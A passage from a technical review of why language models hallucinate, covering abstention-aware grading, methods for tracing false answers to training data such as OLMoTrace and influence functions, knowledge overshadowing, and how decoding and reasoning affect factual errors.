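Results from two OpenAI models show how such grading can mislead. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and only 20.8% incorrectly, because it abstained on the other 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini nearly stopped abstaining and was slightly more accurate than o4-mini, at 21.8% against 20.2%.

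The usual remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. A model whose answer has probability $q$ of being right can expect

$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

points from giving it. This is positive only when $q$ is greater than $t$. For $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs 3 points (the 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2). An answer with an 80% chance of being right is then worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should give it. With a 70% chance, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, and the model should abstain.

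Penalties of this kind are common in human exams, and researchers had already tried them on language models. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the prompt and adding it to the main tests instead of creating more specialised tests. A model could then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

Penalties also magnify the effect of grading mistakes. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a failed exact match may only mean that the reference list was missing a valid answer. Under ordinary grading, the model loses 1 point when a valid answer is marked wrong. At $t = 0.75$ it loses 4, which is the 1 point it should have received plus a 3-point penalty.

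### Tests of changed grading and changed rewards

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether different grading would favour a simple method for reducing hallucinations. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged that its answers disagreed. The table gives average scores per question with and without this check.

| Model | Accuracy, grading not stated | With the check | Score when an error costs 1 point, penalty stated | With the check |
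|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check reduced every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, the check improved every score, even when the prompt didn't mention the penalty. The deduction alone was therefore enough to reverse the incentive. Stating the penalty also helped, because the models adjusted to it. Grok 4's score without the check rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the prompt stated the penalty.

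The models did not adjust enough. When the scoring deducted 3 or 9 points for an error and the prompt included this rule, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

This experiment shows which method a developer would choose under each kind of grading, but not that past grading caused the hallucinations of current models. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers optimise test scores throughout development, but they did not trace any developer's decisions. OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini even though it abstains often enough to lose accuracy, which is a counterexample to the claim that developers always maximise accuracy.

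Training experiments give more direct evidence about the cause. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes rewarding models for saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The size of the reward controlled the balance between answering and abstaining. So rewards can change how much a model guesses, but we can't tell from this how much of the guessing in existing chat models came from the rewards used to train them.

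Public tests may not be the only source of the incentive to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that training on human preferences rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct, and that grading by other language models makes this worse. If so, changing the leaderboards would leave part of the incentive in place.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that language models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining when uncertain, although some researchers and journalists have concluded that hallucination is inevitable. They give the example of a system that combines a question-and-answer database with a calculator. It answers questions in the database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and calculations such as 3 + 8, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. Because such a system never hallucinates,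 their theorem makes errors inevitable only for calibrated models, which base models tend to be.

This also limits what the theorem can explain about Kalai's birthday, because DeepSeek-V3 is a chat model. Its post-training may have made $\delta$ large, and then the formula sets no useful minimum. The theorem explains why a base model would tend to invent a date, but not why post-training failed to stop the chat model from doing so. Possible reasons include grading incentives and the internal computation that determines whether the model answers or abstains.

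The database avoids errors by answering very little. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work on this trade-off by Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and by Kalavasis and colleagues (2025). For broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. This result doesn't rule out a useful model that rarely hallucinates.

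A model that abstained whenever it lacked a fact would still make errors that have another cause. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled out one of them. They asked models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families to choose the right scientist without web search. Across 2,925 questions, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% when the models saw only the two names as options. The models made many of these errors even when they correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts.

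The same thing happens with everyday knowledge. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. On 500 practical questions with a similar trap, the error rate was 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek.

Hu and colleagues attribute such errors to frequency in the training text, where short distances usually appear with walking. Their mathematical account assumes that the details of the prompt don't change the relative weight of the two options, so it covers only an extreme case. They observed only the models' answers, not the computation behind them. Whatever their cause, these errors would persist in a model that abstained only when it lacked a fact.

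## Tracing a false statement to training text

The statistics of a model's training text can explain why it tends to guess, but not why it gave a particular wrong answer. To explain a particular answer, researchers look for the training documents it came from. They can search the training text for the same words, estimate how much each document changed the model, or look for a more common association that displaced the correct one. These methods often identify different documents, because the documents that state a claim aren't always the ones that most affected the model.

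### Searching for the same words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds phrases in a model's answer that also appear word for word in its training text. It works with the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, including the fine-tuning material.

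A suffix array makes the search quick. It is an index of every position in the training text, sorted by the tokens that follow. The program can look up a phrase by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 40 steps. If the whole phrase isn't there, the program can compare it with the neighbouring entries in the sorted list to find how much of its beginning does occur. Starting one lookup at each token of the answer finds all the longest matches.

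Most matches are ordinary phrases. To find distinctive ones, the tool multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens in the answer. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them with BM25, a standard search formula that gives higher scores to documents sharing rare words with the question and answer. In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, finding the matches and documents took 4.46 seconds per answer on a machine with 40 terabytes of fast disk storage and no graphics processors.

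In one example, the model wrote that "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", and OLMoTrace found the same words in the training text. A user can open the document, and often the original web page, to judge whether the source is reliable. The same search can find the source of an error. According to HKUST Library's *Look Inside an LLM with OLMoTrace*, a 13-billion-parameter OLMo model falsely claimed that its knowledge ended in August 2023. The institute traced the claim to post-training data and used the finding to improve the 32-billion-parameter model.

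Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the answer, or even as evidence for it. If a model wrote that Kalai "was born on 3 July", those words would match documents about many other people. Even a document that made the false claim about Kalai might have had little effect on the model, which could have learned the date elsewhere or guessed it. Many matches are also off topic, with GPT-4o rating 63% of the top-ranked documents as relevant.

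The lack of a match, which HKUST Library suggests may indicate a hallucination, is also weak evidence, because a true statement in new words would have no match either. Even small changes can defeat an exact search. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), renaming the variables in code broke the matches into short, common fragments. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method at ranking the true source.

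### Estimating a document's influence

An *influence function* estimates how an answer would change if a document had a little more weight in training. For a document $m$ and an answer $q$, the standard formula is

$$\text{change in loss on } q \;\approx\; -\,\nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(m)$$

per unit of added weight. The loss $L$ is the penalty for giving a text low probability, so a negative result means that the document makes the answer more likely. The gradient $\nabla L(m)$ lists how quickly the loss on the document would rise as each parameter increased. Training on the document moves the parameters the other way. The Hessian, $H$, describes how sharply the loss on the whole training text curves as the parameters move. Where it curves sharply, the rest of the text holds the parameters in place, and multiplying by the inverse Hessian shrinks their estimated movement. Where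 the loss is nearly flat, a single document can move them further.

Suppose a model had only two parameters, with curvatures of 10 and 0.5. If the document's gradient is (2, 2), multiplying it by the inverse Hessian gives (0.2, 4). With an answer gradient of (1, 1), the formula gives −4.2, nearly all of it from the second parameter. Without the Hessian, the two parameters would contribute equally.

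For a model with eight billion parameters, the Hessian has 64 quintillion entries, and the method also needs a gradient for every training document. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply influence functions to language models this large, with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. It used EK-FAC, which approximates each layer's curvature with much smaller matrices. Anthropic's summary of the paper, which has the same title, reports that EK-FAC was about as accurate as older estimates and orders of magnitude faster. The researchers could save more time by using a word-based filter to choose which documents to compute gradients for.

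Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the proximal Bregman response function, which describes how the finished model would change if it trained further on a document while staying close to its current parameters and outputs. Bau Lab's *Importance of training data points* explains that influence functions approximate this well but are unsuitable for predicting what would happen if developers retrained the model from scratch without the document. A high score therefore describes how sensitive the finished model is to the document more than how the document affected its original training. Grosse and colleagues also found that patterns of influence varied greatly with model size. Many of the answers they studied came from an assistant larger than any of their four models, so they weren't sure how far their conclusions applied to it.

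In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) removed the need for a filter. Their method, TrackStar, compresses each document's gradient to 65,536 numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are. It corrects for curvature and scales every gradient to the same length, because otherwise long, irrelevant documents tend to rank highest. It also gives less weight to whatever the test questions have in common, such as their wording. A document's score is the similarity between its compressed gradient and that of the answer. For an eight-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens of web text, the index of 365 million passages took up 87 terabytes.

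Chang and colleagues tested the method on 5,415 facts, with prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". For each fact, they checked whether any of the ten highest-ranked passages stated it. They then trained the model for one more step on each of these passages and measured the average change in the probability of the correct answer. The table compares TrackStar with BM25 and Gecko, a model that searches by meaning.

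| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Ordinary search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that stated the fact, but a training step on those passages changed the model less. This test somewhat favours TrackStar, because its score estimates the effect of such a step. Another model judged whether each passage supported the fact, and a manual check found that 13% of its acceptances and 11% of its rejections were wrong.

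Easy tests can make an influence method look far better than it is. TRAK, an earlier method, scored 0.401 on a ranking measure from 0 to 1 when it searched about 300 sentences for the right one. When Chang and colleagues used it to search 19.6 million sentences, its score fell to 0.001.

They also traced 1,592 answers that their model got wrong. For 28.5% of them, at least one of the top ten passages supported the "wrong" answer, but many of these answers were correct. For example, the model had called Ricky Gervais an actor when the reference answer was "comedian". More often, the passages only partly matched the question. When the model said that the word "Présent" was English, one influential passage was a web page repeating the notice "Sorry, this entry is only available in English". The passage doesn't mention the word, but it would make "English" a more likely answer to any question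 about language. So the model probably didn't copy this error from a false document, and deleting false documents would not have prevented it.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports that the effect of one document spreads so thinly over billions of parameters that it is hard to detect, so it uses gradients of the model's internal representations instead. *Under the Influence* (2026) tests several influence methods on grammatical patterns. At best, 86% of the top ten documents contained the right pattern for one type of sentence with "there", but only 30% did for reflexive pronouns such as "herself". A method that works for one kind of output may therefore fail on another.

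### Removing the documents and training again

The direct test of whether documents caused an error is to remove them, retrain the model and see whether the error disappears. *DATE-LM* (2025) planted errors in the training data, for example by replacing "Italy" with "Canada". It then removed the ten examples that each method ranked highest for each name, and retrained the model. The new model repeated the planted errors less often when influence methods had chosen the examples than when simpler baselines had. This is good evidence that influence methods can find the examples that cause an error, at least when the error is known and planted.

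Planting facts also lets researchers check an attribution method without retraining. *DataDignity* (2026) trained chat models further on invented encyclopedia articles, asked five questions about each one, and tested whether attribution methods could pick out the article behind an answer from a collection that included misleading alternatives.

Retraining takes far too much compute for routine use on large models. To measure the effect of one passage exactly, *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) needed pairs of full pre-training runs that differed only in 194 tokens. It inserted the passage at step 200 of 9,536 and repeated the experiment with eight random seeds. It measured changes in the model's parameters and loss, not whether the model stated a particular fact.

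Removing one document can also be misleading. If 50 pages repeat the same false birthday, deleting any one of them may change nothing, even though together they caused the error.

### Words that trigger a wrong answer

A wrong answer may come from a pattern across thousands of documents, none of which contains the false statement. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the prompt describes a successful singer born in New York whose name begins with "El". Elvis Crespo would fit, but OLMo-7B tends to complete the name as Elton John, who was not born there. Adding that the singer never watched *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" even more likely, because he wrote songs for the film.

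Sun and colleagues call the words responsible a *subsequence*. These are tokens from the prompt in their original order, though not necessarily next to each other. The strength of the association between a subsequence $s$ and an output $o$ is

$$\Psi(o, s) = \log \frac{P(o \mid s \text{ is in the prompt})}{P(o)}$$

If some words raised the chance of "Elton John" from 1% to 20%, $\Psi$ would be ln 20, or about 3. On this account, the model hallucinates when the wrong answer is more strongly associated with the prompt than the right one.

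To find the words behind a hallucination, the method creates 512 variants of the prompt by replacing random tokens with similar ones. It then looks for the combination of original tokens that most raises the chance of the same wrong answer, starting with single tokens and adding more. Sun and colleagues tested the result by keeping half of the prompt's tokens and filling the gaps with random tokens or text from other models. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the same hallucination returned 46.5% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the best standard method that finished the test. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 42.5% and 27.5%.

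The researchers changed everything else in the prompt, so these results are good evidence that the chosen words can cause the error. But the results also include answers that the model may give to almost any prompt. On one set of numerical questions, every method reproduced the Llama model's hallucinations more than half the time, which suggests that the model had a default answer.

They then looked for the same associations in Dolma, the public training text of OLMo-7B, which has about 400 million documents. They calculated what share of the documents containing the trigger words also contained the wrong answer. This share correlated at 0.72 with how often the trigger reproduced the hallucination. The result is consistent with the model having learned the associations from Dolma, but they did not test this by changing the training text.

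### How frequent facts overshadow rare ones

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, gave the name *knowledge overshadowing* to cases where a model combines true facts into a false answer because it responds to the more common condition in the question and neglects the rarer one. Hu and colleagues give an example with a negation. When asked whether Fermi or Einstein did not formulate special relativity, a model may still choose Einstein, because his name is so strongly associated with relativity.

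Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, measured the effect in training data that they controlled. In one dataset, five invented events had the location "Dubai" and a sixth had "Istanbul". A model overshadows the rare fact if it also answers "Dubai" for the sixth event. The relative hallucination rate $R$ is the rate of such errors divided by how often the model correctly gives the frequent answer. With $P$ as the ratio of frequent to rare examples, here 5, they found that

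$$R = \alpha \log \frac{P}{P_c}$$

where $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of $P$ therefore adds the same amount. If $R$ were 20% at a ratio of 5 to 1 and 30% at 10 to 1, the law would predict 40% at 20 to 1.

In two other experiments, $R$ rose along the same kind of curve with the length of the prompt relative to the words that distinguish the rare fact, and with the size of the model. Zhang and colleagues fitted the law to models trained from scratch on artificial token sequences, then used it to predict errors in models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences. The predictions were off by 8.0% on average, as when the predicted rate is 54% and the actual rate is 50%. Training a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the artificial data took 40 hours on four A100 graphics processors.

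The law was fitted to ratios between 2 to 1 and 100 to 1, and it can't hold indefinitely, because error rates can't keep rising. It is also hard to apply to real training text, because people can state the same fact in many ways. Zhang and colleagues asked OLMo-7B for outstanding female AI scientists, and its list included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. In Dolma they counted 431 mentions for men and none for women. But the model's list also included Fei-Fei Li, a woman who works in AI, so the count probably missed relevant text.

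The effect of prompt length is easier to test, even in a closed model. GPT-4o gave a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box a 0% chance of being alive when the question was short, but a 50% chance when a longer description of the experiment surrounded the same word "dead".

### From Elon Ganor to Elon Musk

*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) followed a similar displacement inside the model. The prompt described a photo artist and technology entrepreneur who had founded several companies. The right answer was Elon Ganor, but the model gave Elon Musk a much higher probability.

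At each layer, the method takes the hidden state at the last position of the prompt and multiplies it by the matrix that normally produces the logits. This shows which words the hidden state would favour if the model stopped at that layer. The method keeps the highest-scoring words. For each one, it finds the prompt token that most supports it, replaces that token with an unrelated one, and measures how much the probability of each of the other kept words falls. A large fall means that both words depend on the same part of the prompt. In the Ganor example, the map of these connections at the last layer centred on Musk and general descriptions such as "technology entrepreneur".

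Bhatia and colleagues conclude that the model learned to associate these descriptions with Musk because the descriptions and his name so often appear together in training text. That is plausible, but they did not search any training text or count how often either name appears. The example also doesn't show whether the model knew about Ganor and the more frequent name displaced the stored one, or whether it knew nothing about Ganor and "Musk" was its best guess. A detector might respond differently in the two cases.

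Another language model scored the method's explanations 0.71 for faithfulness on Racing Thoughts, a set of prompts where a small detail determines the right interpretation. The next best method scored 0.59. The four models tested had between 135 million and about one billion parameters. Bhatia and colleagues also measured how strongly the hidden state at the last layer favoured words that fitted the context, and this measure had a correlation of −0.86 with the error rate. Some correlation is expected, because the model computes its answer from that same hidden state. The measure also requires knowing the intended meaning in advance, so it can't detect errors on new questions. The explanation method needs the model's parameters and an extra run for each word it tests, but no training text.

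### Why outsiders can't trace most errors

Most developers keep their training text private, so outsiders cannot search it or count how often two names appear together, even if the model's weights are public. Influence functions need both the training text and the weights, and TrackStar also uses statistics that the training program records as it runs.

A web search is a poor substitute for searching the training text because it can show that a false claim exists online, but not that the developer trained the model on that page. It would also miss private fine-tuning data, and the Allen Institute found its model's false knowledge cutoff in fine-tuning data. With a closed model, outsiders can instead change the prompt and see how the output changes. Sun and colleagues used only OpenAI's programming interface to investigate why GPT-4o, given the web link to one paper, summarised a different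 paper, which introduced a training method called Adam. Fragments of the link were enough to make Adam reappear in the output, even when random text replaced the rest of the prompt.

Developers could run OLMoTrace's text search on their own models, since it works with any model whose full training text is available. Influence estimates are harder to apply to chat models. *DebugLM* (2026) notes that the estimates become unstable when training has several stages with different data and goals, and proposes teaching models to keep track of their sources during training.

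## Testing whether the choice of words during generation caused the error

Anyone who can run a model can change its decoding settings, which control how it chooses words, but few people can search its training text. If DeepSeek-V3 gives Kalai's birthday as 03-07, a researcher can repeat the prompt under different settings. If the right date then appears often, the original way of choosing words helped cause the error.

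### What temperature and nucleus sampling do

When a model samples its words, it divides every logit by the temperature, $T$, before applying softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities depend on the temperature as follows.

| Temperature | Token with logit 2 | Token with logit 1 | Token with logit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
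| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |

If the most likely token begins the right answer, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of choosing it from 67% to 87%. If the second most likely token is the right one, the same change halves its chance. Raising the temperature helps only a little, because temperature doesn't change how the tokens rank. At $T = 2$, the wrong token is still the most likely choice, and the third token is twice as likely as at $T = 1$.

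*Nucleus sampling*, also called top-p sampling, draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. With $p = 0.9$ and a temperature of 1, the first two tokens make up 91%, so the third drops out and the others rise to 73% and 27%. This prevents some wild errors, but also makes the right answer impossible if it starts with the third token.

*From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) reports that accuracy fell steadily as temperature rose, with small Llama models sometimes losing over 60% of their accuracy. But the test used only questions that each model had already answered correctly, so randomness could only lower accuracy. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) used questions about supplied documents, without that selection, and found more mixed results. A temperature of zero was the most accurate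 in 54 of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. With the shorter documents, the best and worst temperatures typically differed by about 2 percentage points, while the best and worst models differed by more than 70.

### Repeating the answer, then changing a word

To test a single error, a researcher keeps the prompt fixed and collects one greedy answer and many samples at several temperatures. If the greedy answer is wrong but the right answer is common among the samples, decoding at least partly caused the error. If the right answer rarely appears, other decoding settings are unlikely to help.

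The researcher then finds the first wrong token, replaces it and lets the model continue. In the birthday example, the researcher replaces "03" with the true day and checks whether the model adds the right month. One success could be luck, since there are only twelve months, so the researcher should also try a different wrong day. If the right month follows the true day much more often than it follows the wrong day, the model has some information about the date.

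In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the first part of this test on 1,000 confident errors by two chat models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. An error counted as confident if the model gave its tokens an average probability of at least 95%. At a temperature of 0.7, the models repeated the same wrong answer about 70% of the time and gave the right one in only 6% to 7% of samples. At a temperature of 1, Mistral repeated its errors 24 percentage points less often but gave the right answer only 5 points more often, so most of the change was from one wrong answer to another.

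Sampling is least likely to change confident errors, which made up only 5% to 16% of all errors in the five chat models that Huang and colleagues compared. Confident errors were at least ten times as common in the chat models as in their base models. That ratio is uncertain because the paper's counts for the base version of Mistral range from 63 to 186, but the increase appeared in every model family.

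Sampling may also do little to change whether a model answers at all. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the highest logit among tokens that begin an answer with the highest among tokens that begin an abstention. In ten chat models, the higher logit matched whether the model answered or abstained under greedy decoding 97.6% of the time. For one unanswerable question, the top answering token's logit was 3.25 higher than the top abstaining token's, which makes it about 26 times as likely to be sampled at a temperature of 1 ($e^{3.25} \approx 26$).

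### When one wrong answer leads to others

Even an improbable wrong choice can have a large effect, because it becomes part of the model's input for everything that follows. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes/no questions about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights. GPT-4 answered that 9,677 was not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but that product is 9,685. When asked separately, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 was not a factor. GPT-4 identified 87% of its false justifications when asked about them separately, and ChatGPT identified 67%.

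Zhang and colleagues called this *snowballing*. Both models began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, so they answered before writing out any calculation. A model with a fixed number of layers probably can't work out such answers in a single step. Error rates were about as high at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9. Asking the models to think step by step cut error rates to at most 10% on the prime questions and 30% on the flight questions, and to zero on the senator questions. However, every question in a set had the same right answer, so a habit of saying "no" to questions about primes could also explain some of the errors.

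If a model later recognises its justification as false, that doesn't prove that its first wrong answer caused the justification. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) tested for a causal link by changing the first wrong fact in 111 answers from GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B and ALLaM-2-7B. The answers were to obscure SimpleQA questions, and each made further claims after the wrong fact. Inserting the correct fact reduced the share of answers with a later error from 92.5% to 48.1%.

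Substituting a different wrong fact left 61% of the continuations free of errors, compared with 55% for the correct fact, a difference that could be due to chance. When asked the question on its own, the models gave the right answer in only 2 of the 111 cases. So the later errors depended on the earlier words, but the models almost never knew a right answer that the first error could have suppressed. Replacing the fact may have interrupted a chain of invented details, or some of the later claims may have been separate guesses that happened to come up less often after a new beginning. Sadi and colleagues attributed just one of the 111 errors to the model committing to a wrong answer when it knew the right one. Their obscure questions made such cases unlikely, whereas Zhang and colleagues had chosen problems whose justifications the models could check.

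*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that in long answers, a claim was more likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim than after a supported one, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest Qwen3 model and 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter model. The ratios differ partly because the smallest model made an unsupported claim 74% of the time even after a supported one, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.35. But the absolute increase was also larger in the 8-billion-parameter model, at about 21 percentage points compared with about 6. The comparison used only answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, which partly controls for difficult topics, though a hard stretch within an answer could still produce several errors in a row.

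Models also correct an error less often when it appears in their own response than when it appears in the user's message. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical errors, mostly in arithmetic and mathematics, in one position or the other, with errors in the response placed at its start. Across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's response. For Claude Sonnet 4, it was 41.4% lower. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap, so these models could correct the error but usually didn't start to. Tsui found almost no examples of self-correction in the usual fine-tuning data.

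The result was weaker for errors that models had made themselves. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected mistakes as if they came from a user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, compared with 67% and 87% in the 2023 experiment, which used problems designed to produce easily checked mistakes. Snowballing therefore occurs in newer models, but few of their ordinary errors seem to come from an early choice overriding something the model knows.

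### Decoding methods designed to reduce errors

*Factual-nucleus sampling* reduces randomness as each sentence progresses. *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (2022) introduced it on the theory that a sentence can begin in many ways, but fewer words will keep it true as it becomes more specific. The method multiplies $p$ by a decay factor after every token and resets it for the next sentence. If $p$ starts at 0.9 and the decay factor is 0.9, the tenth token comes from the smallest set of tokens with at least 35% of the probability. That set often contains only one token, which makes the choice greedy. In the original tests, the method balanced accuracy and variety better than ordinary nucleus sampling did. It can prevent unlucky draws late in a sentence, but it can't help when the model's top choice is wrong.

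*DoLa*, short for decoding by contrasting layers, can change the order of the tokens. Like Bhatia and colleagues' tracing method, it calculates which tokens the model would favour if it stopped at an earlier layer. It picks the layer whose probabilities differ most from the final ones, and then scores each token by

$$\log \frac{p_{\text{final}}(x)}{p_{\text{early}}(x)}$$

after discarding tokens that are very unlikely at the final layer. As an invented example, suppose "Sydney" rises from 30% to 45% between the two layers and "Canberra" from 5% to 35%. Greedy decoding would name Sydney as Australia's capital, but DoLa would choose Canberra because its probability grew sevenfold. The method assumes that later layers add factual knowledge, so a token whose probability grows late is more likely to be true.

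*DoLa* (2023) reported large gains for the first LLaMA models on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and gains of 2 to 4 points on FACTOR, which asks models to choose a true continuation of a passage. The best layers to contrast differed between the two tests. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa on ten models, tuning it for each. On TruthfulQA questions with one right option, accuracy rose from 26% to 32% for the original LLaMA and from 23% to 26% for Pythia. Accuracy stayed the same for five models and fell for three, including a drop from 44% to 39% for Qwen 2 72B. The paper also found that a scoring mistake had inflated some of the original gains.

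The failures probably occurred because right and wrong answers began to gain probability at the same layer, so comparing that layer with earlier ones did little to show which was true. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a gain of about 5 points for Gemma-7B on TruthfulQA but a loss from contrastive methods for Gemma-2-2B on FACTOR. Huang and colleagues found that DoLa removed 8.3% of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's confident errors while preserving 97% of its right answers. None of the four other generation-time methods they tried removed more.

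Chakrabarti reduced unsupported claims by far more, 35% to 74%, by using a stronger model during decoding. Where the two models disagreed sharply, the method reduced the probability of tokens whose disagreement was far from the average. Because the method kept the average disagreement fixed, Chakrabarti argues that the benefit comes from removing risky choices. But the stronger model's probabilities determine which choices count as risky, so they may add knowledge that the original model lacks. Choosing different words can therefore prevent many errors, but the original model may not have been able to choose them unaided.

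### Whether written reasoning helps

Reasoning before answering also changes the tokens that precede the answer, and it avoids the immediate yes or no that led to errors in the snowballing experiments. Calderon and colleagues found that, for single facts, reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. Some of the benefit comes from the extra computation. In *Thinking to Recall* (2026), replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler still improved recall, but never as much as real reasoning did.

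Reasoning for longer doesn't keep adding to this benefit. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) varied the length of reasoning in 14 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, without web access. For most of them, longer reasoning didn't consistently improve accuracy. On SimpleQA, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5 and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, but fell by about 4 for Grok-3 mini.

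These changes mostly reflected how often the models answered. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer when it reasoned less. When Grok-3 mini stopped giving a wrong answer, 93% of the time it abstained rather than answering correctly. In one example, gpt-oss-20b invented supporting details as it moved from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", which was wrong. Zhao and colleagues point out that further computation by a fixed model can't add information about the answer that it doesn't already contain. It can still make stored information easier to retrieve, which is why switching reasoning on may help even when extending it does not.

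But longer reasoning doesn't always increase guessing. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that reasoning models hallucinated more than other models on questions about invented people and things, but that gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at its medium reasoning level than at its low one. Training may account for some of the difference between models. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) links training with only imitation or only reinforcement learning to more factual errors, and training with both to better results.

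The effect of reasoning also depends on the type of question. In *HalluWorld* (2026), extended thinking reduced Claude Opus 4.6's errors about details it could read in the supplied text from 3.7% to 1.7%, but increased its errors about cause and effect from 20.1% to 25.2%. A long reasoning trace is poor evidence that reasoning caused an error. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), gpt-oss-20b wrote an average of 174 tokens on the TriviaQA questions it missed and 41 on those it got right, but harder questions could explain both the length and the errors.

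### How many errors decoding explains

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) give the most direct estimate in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, which examines the probabilities at the first token of short answers. They tested nine Qwen and Llama chat models on 3,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, using greedy decoding. In 16% of the smallest models' errors and 47% of the largest Llama's, tokens that could begin the right answer had a combined probability of at least 20%.

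Most of these cases are weak evidence that decoding was at fault. In about 80% of them, the model chose a first token that matched the correct answer but then continued differently, for example with "Adam Levine" when the answer was Adam Smith. A high probability for "Adam" doesn't show that the model favoured Adam Smith. The evidence is clearer when greedy decoding chose a first token that didn't match, which happened in 2.9% to 10.2% of all errors.

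In one such case, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The tokens "Saint", "St" and "C" together had a probability of about 50%, but greedy decoding chose "Mos", which had 31%. Adding up the probabilities of the three tokens would have corrected the first token. Yeom and colleagues found such splits mainly in small models and base models. In large chat models, the right answer's probability was usually concentrated on one token, and a wrong token had a higher probability.

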